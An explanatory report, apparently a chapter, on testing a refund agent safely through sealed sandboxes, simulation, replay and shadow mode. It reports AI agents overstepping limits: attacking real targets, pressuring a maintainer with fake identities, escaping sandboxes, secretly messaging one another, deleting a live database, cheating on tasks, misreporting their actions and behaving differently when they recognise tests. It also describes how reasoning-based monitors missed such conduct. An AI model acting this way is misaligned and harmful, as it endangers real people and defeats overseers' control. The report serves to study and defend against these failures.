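AISI's sandbox worked as configured. Staff had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under the conditions a real attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such actions.

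In the most serious case, an agent tried to place malicious code in a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July. General security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

AISI named several causes besides the open connection. Nobody had told the agents not to use it against real people. Some prompts wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within its intended scope, although agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct. AISI was not monitoring the tests as they ran, and it had been too slow to reconsider an old judgement about internet access as models improved.

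A test like the retailer's would have found this connection open, but the testers meant it to be open. Each deliberate opening therefore needs a written reason and a limit on what can pass through it. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time. It also promised finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. AISI searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. By 1 October, AISI had made the promised changes and was resuming most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

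### Escape

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped from sandboxes that OpenAI had closed to the internet. The agents could still use an internal service for installing software, which had its own internet access, and they got out by exploiting previously unknown weaknesses in it. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

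OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. Such a test can show that the known routes are closed, but it can't rule out an undiscovered flaw. It can also draw attention to every service the agent can reach, since each is part of the seal. If the refund agent's sandbox shares a logging system with the live shop, the retailer has to test the logging system as well.

A partial repair can leave a test environment unsealed. An internal OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the later response did not know how much it mattered. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, after which OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed exposed credentials and resumed testing. Agents regained access by another route on 8 July, the day OpenAI gives for the completed rebuild, and security staff did not uncover the activity until 19 July. The US agencies'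 practices now include verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work.

OpenAI says the agents were mostly trying to cheat on tasks they could not solve. Its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable before they run it. The retailer should likewise confirm that every simulated request has a legitimate outcome the agent can reach with its tools, which may be handing the case back to staff. If the dummy payment service always times out, for example, a persistent agent may look for another way to pay the customer.

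OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' written reasoning during these tests. The company calculates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also redesigning its networks so that one compromised service no longer gives access to the internet, and automating attacks on its own isolation to look for gaps.

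Martin regards the lack of monitoring as the failure common to all these cases. A monitor can also fail if it relies on the model's own reasoning. New monitors that Anthropic tried, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. For the refund agent, a connection to an unapproved address should count as a breach whatever the agent has written about it.

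Governments have so far responded mostly with guidance. The US and Australian documents are advisory, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not intend to mandate requirements. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that the EU's AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents, and that OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt notice when a model circumvents security controls. Such duties begin only once a company knows what happened, and Anthropic did not find a January incident until August.

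### Why instructions do not seal anything

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent working on a separate development database has no live records to delete, even if it ignores instructions.

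Unlike the freeze, which was an instruction, Anthropic's prompts made a false claim about the environment. Such a claim can do more damage than saying nothing. If the refund agent has read that all its customers are invented, a $5,000 payment looks harmless, and any sign that a customer is real looks like part of the exercise. Anthropic now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies even if someone has misconfigured the network.

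Instructions can change how an agent behaves. When Anthropic replayed parts of one incident and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model involved, Opus 4.7, went ahead much less often. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of its public product. But if better instructions reduced an agent's breaches from one run in ten to one in a thousand, there would still be about six breaches over the retailer's 5,990 requests.

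Understanding the harm does not reliably stop a model either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the AISI incident using simulated replicas. They found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, and they found similar results in other companies' models. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

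### Realism against isolation

Sealing a test environment more tightly usually makes it less realistic. AISI allowed internet access in its tests because real attackers have it, and a model that can't download ordinary tools may seem less capable than it is. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks, and AISI's finer network controls are an attempt to preserve some realism while still containing the model.

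The refund agent's case is easier because it needs only a few known services and no open internet. The retailer can make the stand-ins for those services more realistic without letting any action take effect. For example, the dummy payment service can reject expired cards and lose its connection as often as the real one does. This takes engineering time, and the stand-ins will still lack any behavior their builders forgot to include.

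Realistic details in a test can cause real harm if the seal fails. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and when the agent had trouble reaching the fictional one, it attacked the real one. If a retailer fills its test database with real customers' email addresses, a single misconfiguration could send thousands of people a promise of a refund. Invented addresses with an ending such as ".invalid", which internet standards reserve so that no real address can use it, avoid this while making the test only slightly less realistic.

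An agent can also discover that a sealed environment is a test. AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox whose only outside connection was to language models. The agent worked out the institute's name, a timeline of the institute's research and the operator's full name from details left in the configuration. An agent that learns it is working for a testing institute may behave differently from one that believes its customers are real.

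This makes bad behaviour in a simulation harder to interpret. In a replica of its worst incident, Anthropic found that two newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the company is cautious about what the result implies for live work. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence. This is sensible because Mythos 5 gave the same justification while acting on the real internet. If the refund agent wrongly pays $5,000 in simulation and writes in its log that the customer is obviously invented, the retailer should still count this as a serious error.

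## Testing in simulation and on recorded cases

Perhaps 20 of the retailer's 10,000 refund requests a month are fraudulent claims for more than $500. In simulation, the refund agent can handle 1,000 such claims overnight, more than four years' worth. A carmaker can test how its software responds when a child runs into the road without putting a real child at risk. Simulation also makes it easier to compare versions fairly, since each can handle the same 1,000 claims. And it can show that a version is hopeless before anyone has spent months on it.

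Simulation gives better grounds for rejecting a candidate than for approving one. If a retailer's agent pays out on a crudely forged receipt, the retailer has found a fault that it must fix. If the agent refuses, the retailer knows only that the agent can handle that forgery from that simulated customer.

### Building the scenario set

The retailer can begin by listing hazards, the ways a wrong payment above $500 could happen. Someone might forge a courier's receipt or claim twice for the same coat, or the agent might misplace a decimal point. Past incidents will add hazards nobody would have thought of. An engineer then turns each hazard into a set of test cases by varying the amount, the evidence and the customer's manner.

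Liu, Wang and colleagues set out a similar procedure for self-driving cars in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026). In *Part II* they apply it to Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. They chose 14 driving skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. These skills cover the types of crash that make up 63.3% of those reported in one Michigan county, so they leave out the types that make up more than a third.

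Each cut-in case combines two values, the distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move across. The team took realistic values from 11,701 recorded cut-ins and sorted the cases by how hard the tested car would have to brake. They dropped the trivial cases and those where no driver could avoid a collision, then sampled the hardest remaining cases most densely. They ran each case three times because the software doesn't always react the same way. The car failed the skill if it collided in any run.

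### What a pass rate can and cannot imply

A scenario set built around hazards has a much higher share of hazardous cases than ordinary work does, so its overall pass rate is not an estimate of live performance. To estimate the live failure rate, the tester multiplies the failure rate for each kind of case by that kind's share of real work and adds the results (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*).

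Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 simulated requests of each of three kinds:

| Kind of request | Real requests a month | Serious errors in 1,000 simulated requests | Expected serious errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 or less | 9,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, above $500 | 380 | 5 | 1.9 |
| Fraudulent, above $500 | 20 | 100 | 2.0 |

Without weighting, the agent's 105 serious errors in 3,000 requests would suggest 350 a month. With weighting, the estimate is 3.9 a month, slightly fewer than the staff's five. The least certain figure in the table is the zero in the top row. By the zero-failure rule, 1,000 requests without an error are consistent with an error rate as high as 0.3%, which could mean 29 misplaced decimal points in the 9,600 small claims made each month. The agent would have to handle about 29,000 small claims without a serious error to lower that limit to one a month, and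 the retailer has more than enough claims on file from last year to run this test.

Testing every scenario on a list doesn't establish the remaining risk, because that also depends on how often each scenario occurs and on what the list omits. Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a system much safer, either. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix dozens of these faults and hardly change the failure rate.

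They also show that the better way to find a fault depends on how common the affected cases are. Written scenarios are more likely to reveal a fault that affects only a rare kind of case, because a random sample of ordinary work would seldom include that kind. If the fault lies in a common kind of case, a tester who divides the effort equally among many kinds will spend most of it on cases without the fault. The retailer therefore needs written scenarios for fraud and a large random sample of last year's requests for everything else.

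### Results of the driving assessment

Liu and colleagues estimate a crash rate by making dangerous events more frequent in the simulator and correcting for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. At each moment, the program identifies the nearby vehicle whose possible moves carry the greatest risk of a crash and makes that vehicle's dangerous moves more likely. If a move is 1,000 times as likely in the test as on real roads, a crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

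Over about 3,500 simulated runs of a town route, Autoware crashed roughly once every 330 miles by this calculation, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers. It passed six of the 14 skills. It collided in 79% of cases when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. It was also overcautious in several of the skills it passed, which a test that counted only collisions would have missed. For instance, it kept too far from a stopped vehicle in about two-thirds of cases.

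The runs also revealed a fault that the skills test had missed. On a small roundabout, the car sometimes stopped and could not continue after another vehicle merged, but only when the two were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after the team reported it. It also casts doubt on the skills test's assumption that a car that passes one case will pass similar ones, because a tester who tried slightly different positions on that roundabout would have seen no problem.

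The testers gave the software the exact positions of all other road users, so it didn't have to work them out from cameras and laser sensors. The crash rate is therefore that of a car with perfect perception. This matters little for a system that did so badly, but one that had done well would still have needed testing on how reliably it could detect other road users with its own sensors.

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on a physical track, where a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases. They present the track test as a demonstration that the method works with real cars, and ten passes rule out only failure rates above 26%.

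### Checking the simulator against results already known

A good way to check a simulator is to have it predict something whose real value is already known. The simulated human drivers in Liu and colleagues' simulator crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with a real rate of 3.00 in Michigan. But the team had adjusted how often the simulated drivers made mistakes until their crashes resembled the real ones, so the match is less impressive than it looks. A stronger check would use data from roads or years not used in the adjustment.

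Zhao and colleagues work through an invented example of a more formal check. On real roads, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios, or 3.4%. In the simulator, it has 45 in 2,000, or 2.25%. The tester wants 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but the data give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises this to 91%. More runs reduce random error, but they can't correct a simulator that is too easy. The tester then improves the simulator, its near-miss rate rises to 2.9%, and the check succeeds.

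The check works for near misses because they are common, but it would be almost worthless for the refund agent's serious errors. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000, a sample of 500 live requests would have a 78% chance of containing no serious errors, and a simulator that never produced one would seem to match reality perfectly. The retailer could instead compare more frequent events, such as requests for more evidence or small overpayments. Good agreement on these would support confidence in the simulator, but would not prove that the simulator gets the rare errors right.

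OpenAI has tested such predictions on a much larger scale. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message and had a newer model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the counts with what happened after release. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

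For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted rates of misbehaviour about as well overall as assuming that each kind would stay as common as in the previous model. The replay was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, which are the changes a promotion gate most needs to detect.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2. A gate with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have let the model through. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations, so any difference from the live results had to come from the simulation. Differences from the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would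 have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Once a version of the retailer's agent is live, the retailer can run the same check before replaying the next version.

### Simulated customers

A refund agent deals with people, so its simulator needs someone to play the customer. Companies commonly use another language model. To test how much difference this makes, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave 451 people 165 airline and shopping tasks to settle with a customer-service agent, then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8%.

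The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They were polite, gave all their details at the start and seldom got angry. In one model's conversations, 1% of the customer's messages were short, compared with 29% for people. Using a stronger model did not reliably help. Rewriting one model's instructions to make it more lifelike moved some of its habits closer to people's but reduced its overall resemblance to them. For the refund agent, the worry is that a model that plays customers too cooperatively may also play fraudsters unconvincingly.

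Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations overestimated the agent on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest, so subtracting a fixed amount from the score would not correct the error. They were also least accurate at simulating speakers of African American and Indian English. A retailer that relied on these simulations could approve an agent that works well for only some of its customers.

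Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. The participants in their own study were acting out instructions and had no money at stake, so they may have been less persistent than people who really want $620 back.

### Recorded cases that cannot respond

Replay uses real customers' cases instead of invented ones, but the records don't show how a customer would have answered a question the staff never asked. Suppose the staff paid a claim for a broken lamp last year without asking for a photograph. If the agent asks for one during replay, nobody can tell whether the customer would have sent it, given up or complained. The records also may not show whether a claim the staff refused was honest.

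Williams and colleagues deal with this by judging only the next reply. In early trials, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. Judging one reply may be enough to forecast a chatbot's misbehaviour, but a refund often depends on several exchanges. The retailer could replay each request until the agent departs from the record, then have a simulated customer continue the conversation, and score the two parts separately.

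Tools raise the same difficulty, since the agent may look up something that the staff never did. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the tools' replies. Another model, shown a real and a simulated run side by side, mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When they gave the first model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past replies and read-only access to some live services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The retailer should use a copy of the courier's records instead of live access, which would connect its sealed environment to an outside system.

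### Backtests and the 888 algorithms

Traders call replay on past prices a backtest, and they have long known that it can mislead badly. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that anyone who tries even a fairly small number of strategies can easily find one with an excellent backtest. Strategies are commonly measured by the Sharpe ratio, which is the return in excess of a safe investment's, divided by how much the returns fluctuate. With five years of prices, the best of 45 unrelated and worthless strategies will have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1 on average, which looks respectable. Analysts rarely report how many strategies they tried, so an investor can't tell whether a good backtest reflects skill or just the best of many tries.

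*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 trading algorithms with at least six months of later results for each. People had written and backtested the algorithms on Quantopian, an online platform. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Measures of how far a strategy's value had swung or fallen were more informative, and a statistical model that combined many features of the backtests explained 17%.

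Some of this weakness comes from the short follow-up. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would still do worse than a safe investment in about one six-month period in four, so even an unbiased backtest would have predicted these results poorly. The study also found that the more often an author had backtested an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short. The short follow-up doesn't explain this pattern, but it would be expected if authors were fitting their algorithms to past prices.

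Teams that revise a prompt after every failed replay can end up with one that handles the recorded refund requests but fails on new ones, so the retailer should log every run and keep a fresh sample of requests for the final test.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model may consider whether the situation it faces is real, while car software brakes for a simulated pedestrian without doing so. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness", and it can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects to be evaluated, or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences. It may also deliberately do poorly on a test of its abilities.

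Suppose the refund agent recognises nine tests in ten and makes no serious errors in those, but makes a serious error in one in 200 of the requests it treats as real. Its error rate in simulation will be 1 in 2,000, the same as the staff's, but its rate in live operation will be ten times that. Running more simulations will make the retailer more confident in the 1 in 2,000 figure without bringing it any closer to the live rate.

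Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mix of conversations from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of three companies' model families. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic, and their style affected the scores. Most agents are also never asked to tell tests from real use, as these models were.

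*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and separately whether it considers the possibility unprompted. Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it thought it was being tested. In tests of whether the model would scheme against its developers, it reasoned about being under evaluation in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of live conversations. These figures probably understate how often the model thinks it is being tested, because it can think so without writing it down.

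There is also evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In March 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, wrote that this recognition had already affected the results of alignment tests, which look for conduct against the developers' intentions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in one set of Anthropic's alignment tests, but it did in about 8% of cases when researchers weakened its internal representation of being tested.

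One remedy developers use is to weaken that representation. This requires access to the model's internals, which a retailer that rents a model doesn't have, and it may change other behaviour too.

Replaying real conversations is practical in more cases. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Those tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". But replay covers only what users have already done. OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Rare and severe failures therefore still need purpose-built tests, which models may recognise more easily.

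The retailer can at least remove the obvious clues from its own scenarios. For example, it could replace the ".invalid" email addresses that protect real customers with addresses at an ordinary-looking domain it owns, which would be just as safe and less conspicuous. It should also replace customers' names in replayed files with invented ones, since blanks would look odd.

Li and colleagues recommend reporting how easily a test can be recognised as a test, alongside its results. The retailer could show each finished conversation to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether it came from a test. If the agent makes more mistakes in the conversations that the copy takes for real, the retailer should not rely on the overall error rate. Similar error rates in both groups would be mildly reassuring, although the copy may not notice the same clues as the agent or may not answer honestly.

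## Shadow mode: running on live inputs without acting

In shadow mode, the refund agent receives a copy of each real request as it arrives, while the retailer's staff handle the original as usual. The agent therefore sees no invented customers that it could recognise as a test, and it has no hindsight from old files. It can look up orders and courier records, but any command that would pay, write or send something goes to a stand-in. The stand-in should return the usual confirmation, because the agent could infer from a reply such as "recorded, not executed" that its decisions don't count. The retailer logs each decision, the time and the information the agent had, and compares the agent's decision with the staff's once both have been made.

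The staff shouldn't see the agent's decision before making their own, or some will copy it. The agent shouldn't see theirs either, but it can by accident if its copy of the file arrives after someone has added a note. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance for automated workflows in software projects, recommends storing each prediction when the workflow makes it instead of reconstructing it from logs later. It also recommends recording who or what made each later correction. If someone reverses a refund after speaking to the courier, that is good evidence of a mistake, but an automatic reversal because a card has expired is not evidence of whether the customer deserved the money.

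### Previewing a payment and testing the payment system

In GitHub's "staged" mode, a workflow shows what it would write and someone inspects the proposal. This corresponds to what hospitals and carmakers call shadow mode. GitHub uses "shadow evaluation" for a further step, in which the workflow writes to a safe target outside production. Staged mode is usually enough when the main worry is poor judgement. Shadow evaluation tests whether the writing itself works, including how it handles permissions, duplicates and several changes at once.

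A reviewer may rightly approve "refund $620 for a damaged coat", and the payment can still go wrong. If the payment service expects cents and the agent's software converts dollars to cents twice, the customer will receive $62,000. If the service is slow to reply, the agent may send the command again and pay twice. A preview shows neither fault, but the retailer can catch both by sending the agent's commands to a dummy payment service and comparing that service's accounts with the log each evening. GitHub advises keeping such a target simple and disposable, and treating the production records as the authority on what happened.

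### After the first disagreement

Like replay, shadow mode can't show how a customer would have answered a question that only the agent would have asked. Suppose the agent would ask for a photograph of a broken lamp, but the staff member pays the customer immediately. If the agent keeps receiving the real conversation, its next decision follows from the staff member's payment instead of its own request for a photograph.

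Agreement on single steps therefore overstates how well the agent would handle a whole case. If steps were independent, an agent that agrees with the staff on 95% of them would agree throughout only 77% of five-step cases. In the other 23%, the record can't be used to test the agent beyond the first disagreement. The retailer should score each case up to and including that disagreement and mark the later steps as untested.

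Cars have the same problem many times a minute. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) develops a method in which a virtual car runs inside a real one. The virtual car receives the real car's sensor readings and makes its own decisions, but can't control the steering or brakes. If it brakes and the real driver doesn't, their positions diverge, and the sensors no longer show what the virtual car would see. The method therefore converts the readings to what they would be from the virtual car's position, and replaces each virtual car with a new one after a limited time. *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) adds triggers that pick out dangerous moments, and proposes running the method in customers' cars. Even perfect conversion can't show how the driver behind would have reacted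 if the real car had braked.

Shadow runs, like paper trading, don't show how people would react to the system's actions. In live operation, someone who gets a refund by giving the refund agent a forged courier receipt might come back the next day with twenty more. A shadow run wouldn't show this, because the agent's approval doesn't pay anyone.

Engineers call a test "open-loop" if the software's decisions have no effect on what happens next, and "closed-loop" if they do. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results from both kinds of test. Among seven systems, how closely a system's planned path matched a human driver's did not predict how well it drove in a simulator. The system with the closest match had the second-lowest driving score.

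A score based on collisions, staying on the road and making progress did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Even so, the system that came third on recorded data came fifth in the simulator. It was so cautious that it lost points for driving too slowly. *iPad* (2025), which describes another driving system, reports that versions with better collision scores on recorded data tended to drive worse in simulation, possibly because recorded road users never react to the car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore recommends testing both on recorded data and in simulation. For the retailer, these results suggest that checking who would have been wrongly paid or refused is more useful than checking how closely the agent followed the staff's steps.

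### Estimating what the agent's own choices would have caused

If the staff sometimes made the choice that the agent would have made, the outcomes of those cases can stand in for the missing ones. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation. The usual formula, as *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives it, is

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

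Here xᵢ is a request, aᵢ is what the staff did and rᵢ is the result, for example 1 for a wrong payment and 0 otherwise. The staff take that action on such a request with probability μ, and the agent would take it with probability π. The formula gives a case more weight if the agent would choose that action more often than the staff do.

Suppose the staff handle 1,000 claims for broken lamps. They pay 20% at once and ask for a photograph for the other 80%, whereas the agent would always pay at once. The 200 claims paid at once each get a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and the other 800 get a weight of zero. If eight of the 200 payments were wrong, the agent's estimated rate of wrong payments on these claims is 5 × 8 / 1,000, or 4%.

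The method works only if the baseline has some chance of taking every action the candidate would take. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) calls this full support and warns that data without it can be drastically misleading. If the staff always ask for a photograph of a damaged sofa, every sofa claim gets a weight of zero. The formula then adds no errors for sofas, as though the agent would never pay a sofa claim wrongly. Common remedies stabilise the estimate, but according to *DOLCE* (2025), they typically either change the group of cases it describes or make no claim about the unsupported ones. Those may be the very cases the retailer needs to know about.

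Firm rules make this problem common. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) explains that the highest bidder always wins in online advertising auctions, so the records never show what would have happened if another advertiser had won. Actions that the baseline rarely takes also cause trouble because their weights are large. If the staff paid only one lamp claim in 100 immediately, a single wrong payment among 1,000 claims would raise the estimated error rate by ten percentage points. In cases with several steps, the weights multiply. If the staff make the agent's choice half the time at each of five steps, only about one case in 32 counts toward the estimate.

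The estimate can also be wrong because the records leave something out. For example, the staff may have paid at once when a customer sounded honest on the telephone. The 200 customers they paid would then be more honest than the rest, and the agent, which would pay everyone, would do worse than 4%. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) notes that nobody can test the assumption that no such hidden factor exists.

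The retailer can solve both problems for small claims by randomizing some decisions. Staff could pay a randomly chosen tenth of lamp claims under $50 without a photograph, which would cost little. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to choose such probabilities in advance. But a sensible retailer would not pay suspicious claims above $500 at random, so this method is least useful for serious errors.

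### Why the agreement rate misleads

Suppose the refund agent has now decided 6,000 live requests in shadow mode, about 18 days' worth, and agreed with the staff on 95% of them. That agreement rate is weak evidence that the agent decides well. If the staff pay 90% of claims, a program that paid every claim would agree with them 90% of the time. An agent that copied all of the staff's mistakes would score 100%, and each time the agent is right and the staff are wrong, its agreement rate falls.

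The 300 disagreements are more informative. Reviewers judge them without knowing which decision came from the agent. The retailer has to put both decisions into the same short format, since the agent's prose style would identify it, and shuffle their order. The reviewers find that the agent was right in 180 cases, the staff were right in 90, and both decisions were acceptable in 30.

The agent won two to one on accuracy, but six of its 90 errors were wrong payments above $500. Its serious-error rate was therefore 1 in 1,000, twice the limit of 1 in 2,000 that the retailer set from its staff's record. The agent might have been unlucky, since an agent whose true rate was exactly at the limit would make six or more serious errors in about 8% of such runs. It still failed the test, which allowed no serious errors.

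The true figure may be worse, because a forged receipt that fools the staff may also fool the agent. The two would then agree, and reviewers who checked only disagreements would miss the error. The retailer therefore also has to check some of the 5,700 agreements. To find serious errors, it can check every case in which both would have paid more than $500, because only about 240 of the 6,000 requests are that large. If the reviewers find two more wrong payments there, the agent's total rises to eight, or 1 in 750.

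For lesser errors, such as honest customers whom both turned away, a random sample is more practical, though it gives a rough answer. If a sample of 300 agreements contains no such errors, there could still be as many as 57 among the 5,700.

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) reports a similar result from a company that schedules home care. A small language model was meant to replace a larger one in deciding which caregivers to contact. The two disagreed on 77 of 880 recorded cases. A professional scheduler judged all 77 blind, along with a sample of 115 agreements, and preferred the small model's decision in 48 disagreements and the existing system's in 29. With the sample weighted to represent all 880 cases, the small model's rate of wrong rejections was 2.4%, compared with 9.8% for the existing system, but its rate of wrong approvals was 27.3%, compared with 19.9%.

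The small model's wrong approvals stood out when the researchers checked its decisions against the scheduler's judgements instead of the larger model's decisions, although another scheduler might have judged some cases differently. Whether the small model is an improvement depends on which mistake does more harm. In home care, an unnecessary message to a caregiver does little harm, whereas for a refund agent, wrong approvals are the errors the gate is meant to prevent.

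### Silent trials in medicine

*The silent trial* describes how testing a hydronephrosis model in shadow mode revealed a fault that had little to do with medicine. From August to December 2020, doctors treated infants as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions from each visit's ultrasound images. The doctors did not see the predictions. The trial covered 523 kidneys from 150 patients, counting a kidney again each time it was scanned. At the chosen threshold, the model classified all 523 as obstructed, including the 387 that were not.

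Of the changes the researchers had found in the new data, the image format caused most of the drop in performance. When they gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, its AUC rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. The model had learned from JPEGs, but the new images were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.84, even without age and side. Replaying the original images could not have revealed the fault, because they were all JPEGs.

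The team then retrained the model and tested it on 711 kidneys from 202 new patients. It recognised 97% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 54% of the others. It also found all six obstructed kidneys in girls, but six are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as 39%, and several of them may have come from the same child.

The trial also depended on the surgeons' own decisions, because the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons eventually operated on it. A model that predicted an unnecessary operation would therefore get credit for a correct answer. A silent trial of this kind measures agreement with doctors as well as accuracy. The retailer would make the same mistake if it treated every refund its staff paid as deserved.

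Hospitals also use silent trials to choose settings and prepare for approval. In a British study, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an AI system read patients' X-rays, but their radiologists and other clinicians could not see its output. The researchers reviewed the output afterwards and used the findings to configure the system and prepare its safety case. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials and off-policy evaluation as preparation for randomised trials, which are expensive.

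The quality of silent trials varies widely. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a global review led by the university's researchers found some trials that used measures with no clinical value. Others reported the bare minimum, with no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote both the review and the hydronephrosis study, wants silent trials to become mandatory and leads a project to write guidelines for them. Without an agreed minimum of evidence, a mandatory trial could easily become a formality.

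### Tesla's shadow mode

In 2016 Tesla described how it would use shadow mode to teach its cars to brake for obstacles detected by radar, which can mistake a bridge or an overhead sign for something in the road. At first the cars would take no action, according to Tesla's text in Just Auto's *Tesla to make more use of radar for Autopilot*. Each car would compare the moments when it would have braked with what its driver did, and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would mark it as harmless. The cars would begin mild braking once the data showed that false alarms would be rare, according to Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot*.

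Shadow mode suits this promotion gate well because the driver's own action shows whether braking would have been a mistake. If the driver passes under a bridge without braking and nothing happens, it would have been. The retailer needs expert reviewers to make that kind of judgment.

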